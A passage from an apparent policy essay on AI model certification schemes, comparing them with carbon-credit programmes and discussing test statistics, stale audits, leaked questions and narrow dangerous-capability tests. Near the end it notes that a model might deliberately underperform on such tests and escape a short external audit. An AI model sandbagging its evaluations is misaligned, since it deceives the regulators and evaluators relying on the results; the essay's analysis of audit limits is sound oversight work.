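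A first certificate might then state that version 4.2 of a named model completed none of the 40 remaining tasks when tested for three weeks with its safeguards off and access to a listed set of tools. The certificate would give the level as AAL-1 because the evaluators worked from outside the model for a short time.

If each task is an independent trial with the same chance of success, zero successes in 40 tasks is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of about 7%. At that rate, 100 attempts would almost certainly produce at least one break-in. A popular model has far more than 100 users, so the certificate is useful evidence but falls well short of showing that the model is safe.

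The certificate also covers only the model, not the products built on it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that people use AI, and encounter its risks, through applications. A company that connects version 4.2 to its customers' computers would need a further test of that product.

The body recognises the management scheme at once for inspecting offices, reading records and interviewing staff. However, if both schemes used the same "recognised" label, many developers would probably choose the management certificate, which is cheaper and carries no risk of an embarrassing test result. The body therefore gives the schemes different labels and forbids the management scheme to describe any model as safe.

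### Where the carbon comparison fails

ICAO can let airlines choose among ten programmes because each eligible credit is supposed to represent one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. AI certificates have no common unit, so a good result on network intrusion cannot make up for a missing test on biological weapons. The fairest remedy in the carbon market, replacing a bad credit with a sound one, is also unavailable because a sound certificate for one model cannot replace a false certificate for another.

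AI also differs in having few developers. A scheme that loses one large client may not survive, and that client may also control access to the models the scheme needs to test. Before withdrawing recognition, the body has to consider who else could do the work. A small market also makes supervision easier. ICAO could not examine every stove project, but a body that receives 30 AI certificates a year could read all of them and repeat ten of the tests. A body with enough staff to do that might not need private schemes.

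AI systems also change much faster than stoves. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and note that experts have not agreed how large a change should trigger a new audit. If a developer updates its model every six weeks and each re-test takes three, the model in use has a valid certificate only half the time, unless the developer delays each update until the re-test is done. A lighter re-test could cover small updates, but someone would have to decide which updates are small, and the developer knows most about them.

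The Forest Carbon Partnership Facility waited three years for full approval from ICAO, which would be far too slow for AI standards. An AI body could recognise schemes on a yearly cycle, provided it could suspend a test within days of learning that its questions had leaked.

Secrecy may be the hardest difference between carbon and AI schemes to manage. Carbon programmes publish their methods, so a forest scientist can object to a baseline. If an AI scheme publishes its questions, developers can train their models on them, and some biological questions would be dangerous to publish. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by Canada's AI safety institute, asks evaluators to provide enough information for others to understand and trust their results. According to AISI, the paper accepts that evaluators should withhold some sensitive material.

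The body could have its own experts examine the secret questions and publish old ones once the scheme stops using them. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that developers promise not to look at or train on test material, and that evaluators plant markers in it that would later reveal whether a developer had broken that promise. These measures would help the body, but the public would still have to rely on its judgement of the quality of the current tests.

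### Recognising less

One response to these difficulties is to recognise schemes only for judging how developers work. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) recommended building certification around lasting governance criteria, such as ethics training for developers, and adjusting technical criteria as AI changes. A rule about who can stop a release still applies to the next model, and it avoids most of the problems with scoring and secret questions.

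As with Malawi's stove programme, though, following the rules does not prove that a company has achieved the intended result. Process certificates would be more useful if verifiers checked how the company responded to bad test results. If a company has had several alarming results but has never delayed a release, it probably doesn't follow its written procedure.

Another reply is to recognise only narrow tests, as the body did with network intrusion. In support of this, Scholefield and colleagues describe Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that one respect, while a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Narrow tests are therefore better at ruling out particular dangers than at proving them. Ruling out a danger still depends on testers seriously trying to bring out the ability, and on the model not deliberately underperforming,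 which an AAL-1 audit may fail to detect.

Narrow recognition has a real drawback, which is that many dangers are not covered by any certificate. But a broad certificate would not remove those dangers either, and it might lead buyers to stop asking about them.

A public authority should still decide for itself whether a developer may release a model that might help someone build a biological weapon. It could use recognised schemes to decide which developers to check first, much as food regulators use private audits under the Codex guidelines. A developer with a good report might get a shorter government test, but would not be exempt from testing.
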